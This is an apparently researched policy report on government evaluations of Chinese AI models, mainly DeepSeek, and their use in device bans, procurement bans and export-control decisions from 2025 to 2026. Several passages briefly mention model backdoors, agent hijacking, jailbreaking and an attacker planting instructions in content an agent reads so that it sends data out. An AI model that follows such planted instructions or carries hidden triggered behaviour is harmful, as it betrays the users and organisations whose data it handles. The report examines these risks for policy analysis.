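# Government Evaluations of Chinese AI Models and Their Use in Procurement Bans and Export-Control Arguments

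## Who evaluates Chinese AI models, and which decisions are at stake

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. DeepSeek is the best known of a group of Chinese developers that includes Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes GLM; and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on hardware they choose.

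Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices within weeks of R1's release. Published test results came later, as did a US order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Meanwhile, a long argument continued over which advanced chips American firms may sell to China. People on all sides of these decisions cite "government findings" about Chinese models, a phrase that covers several quite different things.

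### The testing bodies

Most of the published US government testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded it in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. It remained within NIST, which described it as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses CAISI because most of the centre's work on Chinese models was published under that name.

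NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's current duties. CAISI is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It is also to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries, including possible backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The list does not give CAISI the power to ban a product or refuse an export.

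CAISI also has no statute of its own. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST. Until Congress does so, the administration can reshape it at will. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Four months later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan for three senior CAISI officials to answer to the White House.

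The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. CAISI and BIS are separate organisations with separate staff, but both answer to the Commerce Secretary. The official who presents a finding that Chinese models lag therefore also oversees the rules on selling chips to Chinese developers. This makes CAISI less independent of policy than a court or an audit office, though it isn't evidence that anyone altered a result.

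Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Department for Business and Trade handles export licensing, whereas in the US one department is responsible for both model evaluation and export licensing. Ministers created UK AISI by administrative decision, and it relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release. NIST lists joint work by the two institutes from both before and after the American one changed its name.

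### Four kinds of government finding

A measured test gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. CAISI (2026) did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. Its staff ran a copy on rented cloud chips and tested it on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics. They used the settings DeepSeek recommends, reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a configuration error, and committed to the set of benchmarks instead of picking among them by result. They estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

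Outsiders can repeat much of the test because they can download the same weights, though two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI ran its own copy of the model, so the test cannot show how DeepSeek treats its users' data.

Legal and data-flow assessments need no benchmark. Officials read a company's privacy policy, find out where its servers are and ask what the local government can demand of it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reasoned this way in the order against DeepSeek that it signed in July 2026 and published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), a news site's account of the order, DHS pointed to servers in China, Chinese laws that give the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure, and the personal information that DeepSeek collects when a user opens an account. The order's footnotes include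 DeepSeek's privacy policy and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app.

DHS also made a different kind of claim, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Testers could at least investigate that claim, though DHS raised it only as a possibility.

Congressional committees, which can recommend a ban but not impose one, base their investigations on documents and testimony. In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives opened a joint inquiry into why American companies were adopting Chinese models, and on 20 November they published the result as the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the inquiry used document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of the Cursor coding tool), company briefings, classified briefings and closed-door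 roundtables. These methods can reveal who uses a model and what they pay for it, which benchmarks would not. But the chairmen write as advocates, opening with a comparison to Huawei's telephone equipment, and outsiders cannot check the part of their material that is in a classified annex.

The last kind is the intelligence or cybersecurity advisory, in which security agencies warn of a threat and suggest defences. In September 2026, for example, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. Such advisories are not binding, and readers must take much of them on trust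 because security agencies seldom publish the intelligence behind their judgements. This advisory also addresses how the companies built their models, not whether a finished model is safe for a hospital or a tax office to use.

These bodies draw on one another's findings. The House committees cite the distillation advisory and a NIST judgement on one of Z.ai's models, and DHS cites an earlier House committee report on DeepSeek. Several documents that agree may therefore rest on fewer independent observations.

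### Three ways of using the same model

Where a user's data goes depends less on who trained the model than on who runs it.

People who use DeepSeek's app, or software that calls its programming interface (API), are using a developer-hosted service. Each prompt, any attached file and the account details go to the developer's servers, which for DeepSeek are in China. Nearly all the privacy concerns in the DHS order apply to this arrangement.

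A company can instead rent the model from a third party. An American cloud provider downloads the weights, runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The prompts then go to that provider, under its contract and the laws of the countries where it operates, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the provider passes it on. Some intermediaries forward each request to one of several hosts, which may include DeepSeek itself, so a careful customer has to check where its requests go.

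The third option is to run the weights on one's own machines, where prompts can stay. There is also no foreign server to block or account to close. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* pointed out, in discussing possible US restrictions, that a company that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it indefinitely.

Running a model locally stops data from flowing to the developer, but it doesn't change the behavior the model learned in training. The model may still slant its answers on political subjects, write insecure code or follow malicious instructions. If it works as an agent with access to email and files, an attacker could still get it to send data out by planting instructions in something it reads. Testing the model's behavior is the right way to assess these risks, which a privacy policy doesn't address.

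Many users will not know which arrangement they have. The House Homeland Security Committee stresses that a firm can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. With this in mind, DHS wrote its order to cover third-party products built on DeepSeek's models as well as DeepSeek's own. The order therefore applies even to copies that never contact a Chinese server, although most of its stated grounds concern data that reaches one.

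### The policy tools and what the law requires first

A device ban forbids an app or service on government equipment or networks. It is the easiest of the tools to use. The head of a federal agency can order one for that agency's systems under the ordinary duty to keep them secure, and a state governor can do the same for state employees. DHS needs only a "known or reasonably suspected" security threat to issue a binding directive to all civilian agencies. None of these officials has to test anything first. Other governments have similar freedom. South Korea, for example, restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

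A procurement ban forbids agencies, and sometimes their contractors, to buy or use a product. The main federal law for imposing one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the act, an interagency body called the Federal Acquisition Security Council assesses the risk from a supplier and recommends an order. The supplier normally receives notice and a chance to respond. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. DHS used this law against DeepSeek. The council must make a finding about supply-chain risk, which does not depend on a minimum benchmark score.

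Congress can bypass these steps by writing a ban into a statute, which requires no finding. It often uses the annual defence bill for this. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the next bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

Device and procurement bans cover only the government's own use. The Commerce Department can restrict private companies' transactions under its supply-chain rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which stem from a 2019 executive order. The Commerce Secretary can prohibit a transaction after finding that the technology comes from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction, and that the deal poses an undue or unacceptable risk to US security. The department used this power in 2024 to stop sales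 of antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. It is the tool best suited to a general ban on a Chinese AI service, though recalling model weights that people have already downloaded would be much harder.

The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. It limits what a Chinese developer can buy from the United States, but does not by itself stop Americans from using the developer's products. Z.ai, for example, is on the list, and anyone can still download its open weights.

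The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains that the Act authorises a list of foreign persons "determined to be a threat" to national security and foreign policy, and that the bureau can change its rules without prior notice or public comment. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides whom to add. The committee can act on risk alone. In November 2026 it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others over a "significant risk" of chip diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that the rule contains no claim that a diversion took place.

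Approval by an interagency panel does not guarantee that a company will be blacklisted. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, a panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Chip export controls are licensing rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. BIS writes them under the same 2018 Act, setting technical thresholds for chips and conditions on where they may go. In November 2026 it tightened the conditions with a rule on sales to third-party data centres abroad, described in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). To impose or relax these controls, the government needs a judgement about national security and foreign policy. It does not need a finding about any AI model, so a CAISI estimate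 of how many months China lags has no formal role in the procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings* dates the first such evaluation to 30 September 2025, almost three years after chip controls on China began.

### Main evaluations and decisions, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the addition of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) to the Entity List | Export decision |
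| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Privacy ruling |
| 31 January 2025 | Texas bans DeepSeek from state government devices | Device ban |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia bans DeepSeek from federal government devices | Device ban |
| February 2025 | South Korea restricts DeepSeek on government computers, as The Korea Times notes | Device ban |
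| 16 April 2025 | The House Select Committee on China publishes a report on DeepSeek | Congressional investigation |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with instructions to CAISI to evaluate Chinese models | Mandate |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI issues its first evaluation of DeepSeek models, by Digital Policy Alert's dating | Measured test |
| 30 September 2025 | The Bureau of Industry and Security extends export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies | Export decision |
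| 10 November 2025 | The bureau suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Export decision |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to China | Export decision |
| December 2025 | A new law targets DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems, as Bot Mutiny recounts | Statute |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Measured test |
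| 10 June 2026 | Hsiao relays reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports | Publication decision (reported) |
| 17 June 2026 | Stan reports that the administration is holding off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | Export decision (reported) |
| After 16 June 2026 | CAISI assesses Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released that day, as NIST records | Measured test |
| 24 July 2026 | DHS signs its order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Procurement ban |
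| After 14 August 2026 | NIST posts an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released that day | Measured test |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation | Advisory |
| 20 October 2026 | DHS publishes the DeepSeek order in the Federal Register | Procurement ban |
| 9 November 2026 | The Bureau of Industry and Security extends the suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January 2027 | Export decision |
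| 16 November 2026 | Johnson reports new limits on AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad | Export decision |
| 20 November 2026 | The House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee publish their joint report | Congressional investigation |
| 25 November 2026 | The Entity List rule on Megaspeed and six other companies appears in the Federal Register, by Bot Mutiny's account | Export decision |

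## The 2025 bans on DeepSeek from government devices and the evidence they cited

The US Navy was one of the first authorities in the world to ban DeepSeek. On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, it told its personnel not to use the company's models "in any capacity", according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of how regulators responded. The Navy cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage", and it could identify the model's origin without testing it.

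Other American authorities followed within a week. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking DeepSeek's web addresses on 28 January, after staff had used the chatbot for about two days. On 30 January the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told congressional staff that they were not authorised to use DeepSeek, and warned that attackers were exploiting it to spread malicious software. The warning was about criminal misuse rather than the company's handling of data. On 31 January NASA's chief AI officer issued a memo forbidding staff to give DeepSeek agency data or to reach its services over a NASA-managed connection. NASA is a civilian agency, so the DHS order of July 2026 now applies to it as well.

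Some states explained their bans in much more detail than others. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on 31 January, citing its links with China. In February, New York cited foreign government surveillance. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave more detail in his executive order of 11 February. According to Christakis and Raj, he relied on security research that had found code in the app capable of sending login details to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier barred from operating in the United States. He also said that the app disables encryption on some Apple devices. Code that can send data is weaker evidence than a recording of the app sending it, but it's reasonable for the person responsible for state phones to act on it. Oregon's administrators blocked DeepSeek on 12 February because it collected users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which could identify a person by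 how they type.

### Australia and other governments

Australia banned DeepSeek from federal systems on 4 February. InnovationAus reported in *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* that Stephanie Foster, secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, acted on the advice of security and intelligence agencies. She found "an unacceptable level of security risk", saying that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data and that a foreign government could demand that data without going through a court. Agencies had to remove all DeepSeek products, applications and web services and block access to them.

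The South Australian Government (2025) issued its own ruling for state agencies, effective the next day, and gave the same grounds in nearly the same words. Both bans rest on the same assessment.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, the official list under the country's protective security framework, still lists Australia's federal ban on DeepSeek, and Global Trade Alert's *Australia* entry shows no revocation date. The same list includes a 2023 direction on TikTok, so the government already had a procedure for apps with foreign-government risks and could use it on DeepSeek without first working out how to evaluate a language model.

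Canada's chief information officer recommended on 7 February that departments restrict the DeepSeek chatbot as a privacy precaution. The OECD's *Netherlands bans DeepSeek AI chatbot for public officials* (2025) reports that the Dutch government barred civil servants from using it after the country's data protection authority warned about uploads reaching China. Japan restricted its use in ministries because of concerns about how it handles personal data, and Denmark's parliament banned it from work devices on 4 March, citing possible surveillance.

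On 29 January, India's finance ministry advised officials to avoid all AI tools on office devices, naming ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, because any of them could expose confidential documents. Britain issued no general ban. Its National Cyber Security Centre called using DeepSeek a "personal choice" for the public but warned that whatever people typed would go to China. Christakis and Raj note that by May the Department for Work and Pensions had banned DeepSeek on its devices while still allowing some other language models.

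### What the privacy regulators found

Privacy regulators have to show that a company broke a particular law, so they documented their evidence more fully than most of the officials who banned DeepSeek from government devices.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 and asked, among other things, whether it kept personal data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. Officials found that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. They concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and that the GDPR did apply.

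The Garante's order of 30 January, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists DeepSeek's breaches. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data. DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU and had failed to answer the regulator's main questions. It also stored users' data in China, which the Garante treated as a breach of the GDPR's security requirements. Only this last ground concerns China. The Garante had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over similar failures of transparency and legal basis.

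The Garante's order forbids two DeepSeek companies from processing the data of people in Italy, but does not ban DeepSeek from devices. It applies to the service DeepSeek hosts, not to downloaded copies of the model. The Garante did not test any model. DeepSeek has since rewritten its policy for European users, and in May 2025 it appointed an EU representative, a week after the Greek regulator ordered it to. Christakis and Raj found that the Italian ban was still in force in January 2026.

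In Germany, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June, on the grounds that it unlawfully transferred data to China. Neither company removed it. Christakis and Raj doubt the commissioner's legal theory because, under European guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from its users isn't making a "transfer" as the GDPR's chapter on data exports uses the term. They think the Italian regulator had a stronger legal basis in the duty to keep data secure.

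South Korea produced the best evidence on where DeepSeek users' data went, but only after its ministries had acted. Several ministries, including those for foreign affairs and defence, blocked access before the middle of February. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the country's spy agency, sent government agencies a notice urging precautions early that month and published its findings on 9 February. According to Interaksyon's *South Korea spy agency says DeepSeek ‘excessively’ collects personal data* (2025), the NIS said that DeepSeek could send chat records to Chinese companies' servers and collected keyboard patterns that can identify individuals.

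Governments generally banned DeepSeek without testing it, but the NIS was an early exception. It also examined the model's answers to sensitive questions in more than one language. Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* reports that when asked in Chinese about Dano, a holiday that Koreans celebrate, DeepSeek described a traditional Chinese festival. Its account of kimchi's origin also changed with the language. These are examples, not a scored benchmark, and they are more relevant to concerns about propaganda than to the security of a ministry's files.

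At the request of South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), DeepSeek paused new downloads in the country on 15 February. It also gave the regulator documents on its overseas data transfers. On 24 April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent (Radio Free Asia, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). The data included the full text of prompts, which went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's parent company, ByteDance.

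DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that DeepSeek needed the transfers for security and to improve the service. The PIPC saw no reason to send whole prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) quoted the PIPC's head of investigations, Nam Seok, who pointed out that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad. DeepSeek's offence was sending data without telling users or asking for their consent. When asked about the findings, the Chinese government said it was not familiar with the "specific situation", according to ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*.

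The inquiry also weakened one of the grounds for the earlier bans. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never collected keystroke patterns and had added the clause to its privacy policy while still designing the service. It has since removed the clause. If DeepSeek's account is true, Oregon blocked the app partly over data collection that the company had announced but never carried out. The PIPC's findings are hard to reconcile with those of the NIS, which had described the collection as confirmed.

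The PIPC told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish its policy in Korean. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek accepted part of the recommendations and resumed downloads on 28 April. The PIPC thus let the consumer app return once DeepSeek changed its practices, even though it had documents showing that prompts had gone to a Chinese company. The PIPC was enforcing privacy law for the public, and a ministry deciding what diplomats may type into a chatbot can reasonably be stricter.

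### The Czech warning, step by step

The Czech Republic's National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) published the most detailed reasoning of any government body that banned DeepSeek in 2025. Its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated 9 July, sets out the argument in 34 numbered paragraphs. Czech law lets the agency issue a warning when it learns of a cybersecurity threat, and this process began with a threat assessment rather than a complaint. The agency drew on its own work and on classified and unclassified information from partners at home and abroad.

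The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, first cited Chinese law. A 2017 statute requires every citizen and organisation to support national intelligence work and keep it secret. Rules from 2021 require technology manufacturers to report security flaws within two days to a Chinese ministry, which passes them to the Ministry of State Security. The rules also forbid disclosing the flaws to foreigners. NÚKIB inferred that these laws could force a company to put the state's interests above its users'.

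The agency then looked for ties between DeepSeek and the state. It noted that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, had attended a symposium hosted by China's premier, that the parent company held official high-tech status, and that its offices were in areas important to Chinese technology. This is the weakest part of the case, since much the same would be true of many successful Chinese technology firms.

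As evidence of intent, NÚKIB next pointed to APT31, a hacking group linked to China's Ministry of State Security that had been attacking an unclassified network at the Czech foreign ministry since 2022. The campaign had no stated connection with DeepSeek, but it gave the agency grounds to think that Beijing wanted Czech government information and would break into systems to get it.

NÚKIB also cited other governments' measures restricting DeepSeek, which it had found in ten countries and territories by 4 April. It argued that such a varied group must have reached its view through "an objective identification and evaluation of the risk". That doesn't follow, because several of those governments had relied on the same privacy policy, and India's measure applied equally to ChatGPT.

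The technical evidence is much stronger. NÚKIB drew on its own and its partners' analyses of DeepSeek's mobile apps. The iPhone app turned off a built-in protection against sending unencrypted data. It also used an outdated encryption method with keys written into the code, where an attacker could find them. The Android app did not properly verify the server's identity, so someone on the same public Wi-Fi could impersonate the server and intercept passwords. Security researchers had separately found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

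NÚKIB also discussed censorship, citing DeepSeek's refusal to talk about the events in Tiananmen Square, but described the subject as "beyond the justification for this warning". Later in the warning, it said that slanted answers could spread through the API into other companies' programs.

On this basis, NÚKIB rated the threat "High", meaning likely to very likely. Under the warning, operators of critical infrastructure and other important systems had to adopt that rating in their own risk assessments and take suitable measures, including in contracts with suppliers. The government imposed the ban through a separate resolution on 9 July, which NÚKIB (2025) announced alongside the warning. The resolution gave ministries and other state bodies 30 days to stop using DeepSeek's products on state-owned devices. Prime Minister Petr Fiala said the government had acted on the agency's warning, according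 to the Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

Both measures cover the app, the website and the API. NÚKIB included the API because a third-party program might send text to China through it without the user seeing DeepSeek's name. Both measures exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if the user runs them locally and they cannot contact the company's servers. The warning also exempts security testing and research. NÚKIB set no expiry date for the warning and no schedule for reviewing it.

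### Whether the reasons reach a copy run locally

The Czech exemption follows closely from the reasons given in the warning. Cutting a local copy off from DeepSeek's servers removes the concerns about the app and the data. The model's answers are still slanted, but that is a secondary concern in the warning.

NÚKIB's exemption applies to models whose "entire source code" people can obtain and analyse, a test written for ordinary software. DeepSeek publishes weights, which are billions of numbers that no one can read for hidden instructions the way a programmer reads code. NÚKIB evidently meant to exempt such models, but their openness offers less assurance than "entire source code" suggests.

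Australia's two stated reasons also apply only to the hosted service, since both concern data that DeepSeek collects. The ban's wording may be broader. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline*, which applies the federal decision to that state's agencies, defines the forbidden products as anything that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". That definition could cover a copy of a model downloaded from an intermediary, even though neither reason applies to it.

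One American ban explicitly covered downloadable open-weight models. On 7 August 2025 the University of Idaho, acting on Department of Energy requirements, prohibited all DeepSeek products, including these models, on equipment owned by the department. Christakis and Raj suggest that the concern was vulnerabilities in the model itself, or licence terms that might compromise federally funded research. Either would be a coherent reason to ban even a copy run offline.

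Some officials who worried about the DeepSeek app were less concerned about the model's weights. Asia Business Daily reported that Ko Hak-soo, chair of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, said companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged" as long as agencies watched for security problems. India's technology minister said that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks.

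### Taiwan's inspection of five Chinese apps

Taiwan restricted DeepSeek well before publishing any test. On 6 February 2025, the OECD already listed Taiwan among the governments with a ban. Later that month, Taiwan's defence ministry reaffirmed a prohibition on Chinese-made AI apps on government and military devices, according to the OECD's *US and Taiwan tighten controls on Chinese AI investments and applications* (2025).

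On 16 November Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's main intelligence agency, published an inspection of five apps: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao. The bureau worked with two police and investigation agencies under the National Intelligence Services Act, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. One part of the inspection covered the apps' security and the other covered the content they generate.

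For the first part, the inspectors used a published standard from Taiwan's digital ministry for the basic security of mobile apps, according to DIGITIMES. They checked each app against 15 indicators. Particle News' *Taiwan’s NSB Flags Security Breaches, Pro-China Bias in Five China-Made AI Models*, an aggregator's summary, gives the number each one failed:

| App | Indicators failed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
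| Tongyi | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 |
| Yuanbao | 10 |
| Yiyan | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 8 |

Common faults included asking for the user's location, collecting screenshots and making users accept privacy terms, whether or not they were reasonable. A failure count gives every indicator equal weight, though some are surely more serious than others. Still, DeepSeek had the fewest failures of the five apps, even though it was the one governments had banned by name throughout the year. Its fame in January 2025 is a better explanation of why governments singled it out than any measured difference in security.

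The inspectors didn't test any American or Taiwanese chatbots, so the counts can't show whether Chinese apps are worse than others. The failures are also in the apps rather than the underlying models, so someone running Alibaba's Qwen weights on a private server avoids the Tongyi app's screenshot problem.

The second part did concern the models' behaviour. The bureau reported that all five produced content in line with the Chinese Communist Party's messages, including distorted history. This could matter to a government office that uses a chatbot to draft briefings, wherever the model runs.

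The inspection seems to have widened an existing ban. On 20 November, ANI's *Chinese CCP-influenced AI sparks outrage as Taiwan imposes government-wide ban*, citing the Taipei Times, reported that Taiwan had formally prohibited Chinese-developed AI in all government agencies following the bureau's investigation. DeepSeek was already banned from official devices, and the military's rule already covered Chinese AI apps generally, so the practical change was probably that civilian offices could no longer use the other four apps.

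### The bans set against the date of the first CAISI evaluation

The table lists the main measures, most of which came well before CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. "None cited" means the authority did not include a test of the model in its stated reasons.

| Date (2025) | Authority | Scope | Downloaded weights | Evidence cited | Model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
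| 24 January | US Navy | DeepSeek's models "in any capacity" | Within the wording | The model's origin and use | None cited |
| 28 January | Pentagon network agency | DeepSeek's web addresses | Outside the block | Staff use of the chatbot | None cited |
| 30 January | Italy's Garante | Processing of data from people in Italy | Outside the order | DeepSeek's reply, privacy policy, storage in China | No |
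| 31 January | NASA | Uploads of agency data; access over NASA networks | Not named | Protection of agency data | None cited |
| 31 January | Texas | State devices | Not named | Links to China | None cited |
| 4 February | Australia | Products, apps and web services | Not named | Data collection, foreign government demands | None cited |
| Early February | South Korean ministries | Access from ministry systems | Not named | Data collection and possible leaks | Sample questions by the NIS |
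| February | New York | Devices managed by the state's technology office | Not named | Foreign surveillance | None cited |
| 11 February | Virginia | App on state devices and networks | Not named | Security research on the app | None cited |
| 15 February to 28 April | South Korea's PIPC | Pause in new app downloads | Outside the pause | Data practices, later company documents | No |
| 9 July | Czech Republic | App, website and API on state devices | Exempt if run locally and cut off from DeepSeek | Chinese law, state ties, hacking, app analysis | Censorship noted, but not as a main ground |
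| 7 August | University of Idaho, for the Energy Department | All products on department-owned devices | Banned | Department guidance on AI | None cited |
| 11 September, in force 1 December | Belgium | Apps on federal staff devices | Not named | National cybersecurity centre's assessment | None cited |
| November | Taiwan | Chinese-developed AI in all agencies | Not named | National Security Bureau inspection | Yes, for content |

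The Navy acted eight months before CAISI published anything on DeepSeek, Australia nearly eight months before, and the Czech government twelve weeks before, so CAISI's results can't have been the reason for any of these decisions. A government can reasonably decide to keep its documents off a server in China without testing the model, because benchmark scores don't affect that risk. The number of countries with a ban is therefore very weak evidence of how many governments have tested DeepSeek's models and found them unsafe.

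Belgium adopted its ban before CAISI's evaluation, but the ban took effect two months after it. Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium* entry records that Vanessa Matz, the minister for government modernisation, adopted the ban on 11 September, after an analysis in June, and that it took effect on 1 December. The assessment behind the ban dealt with data protection and sensitive information, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek use halted across Belgian federal workplaces*, and Matz described the ban as preventive.

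Taiwan's November prohibition is the only measure in the table adopted after CAISI published its report. The National Security Bureau reviewed international cybersecurity reports before its inspection, and CAISI's may have been among them. But officials cited Taiwan's own inspection as the reason for extending the ban.

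## What the first US evaluation of DeepSeek measured

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, when most of the device bans were already in force. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described it as the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek's models with the leading American ones. CAISI announced six findings, on performance, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaking, Chinese Communist Party narratives and adoption. CAISI did not always compare the same DeepSeek and American models, so each number should be interpreted in light of the specific models compared.

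CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) and V3.1 (released that August). It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the rest covered security and censorship.

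Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of through the company's API. The results therefore describe how copies of the models behave on anyone's hardware, including the offline copies the Czech government had exempted from its ban. They do not cover how DeepSeek's app handles user data.

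### Performance

The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every performance benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where CAISI said the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks".

That figure covers very different gaps. In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that included scores for most of the same models on eight benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

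| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking-competition exercises | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Similar questions in many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
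| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

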